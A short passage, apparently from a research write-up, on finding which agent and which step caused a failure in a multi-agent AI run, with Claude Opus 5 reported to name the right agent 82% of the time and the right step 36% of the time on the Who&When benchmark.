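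An investigator could then apply the coarse-to-fine search to the group, first redrawing one agent's messages at a time and then the steps of the agent that mattered. Identifying the agent is also easier than identifying the step for models that only read the transcript. On Who&When's long runs, Claude Opus 5 named the right agent 82% of the time and the right step 36% of the time, partly because there are fewer agents than steps to choose from.
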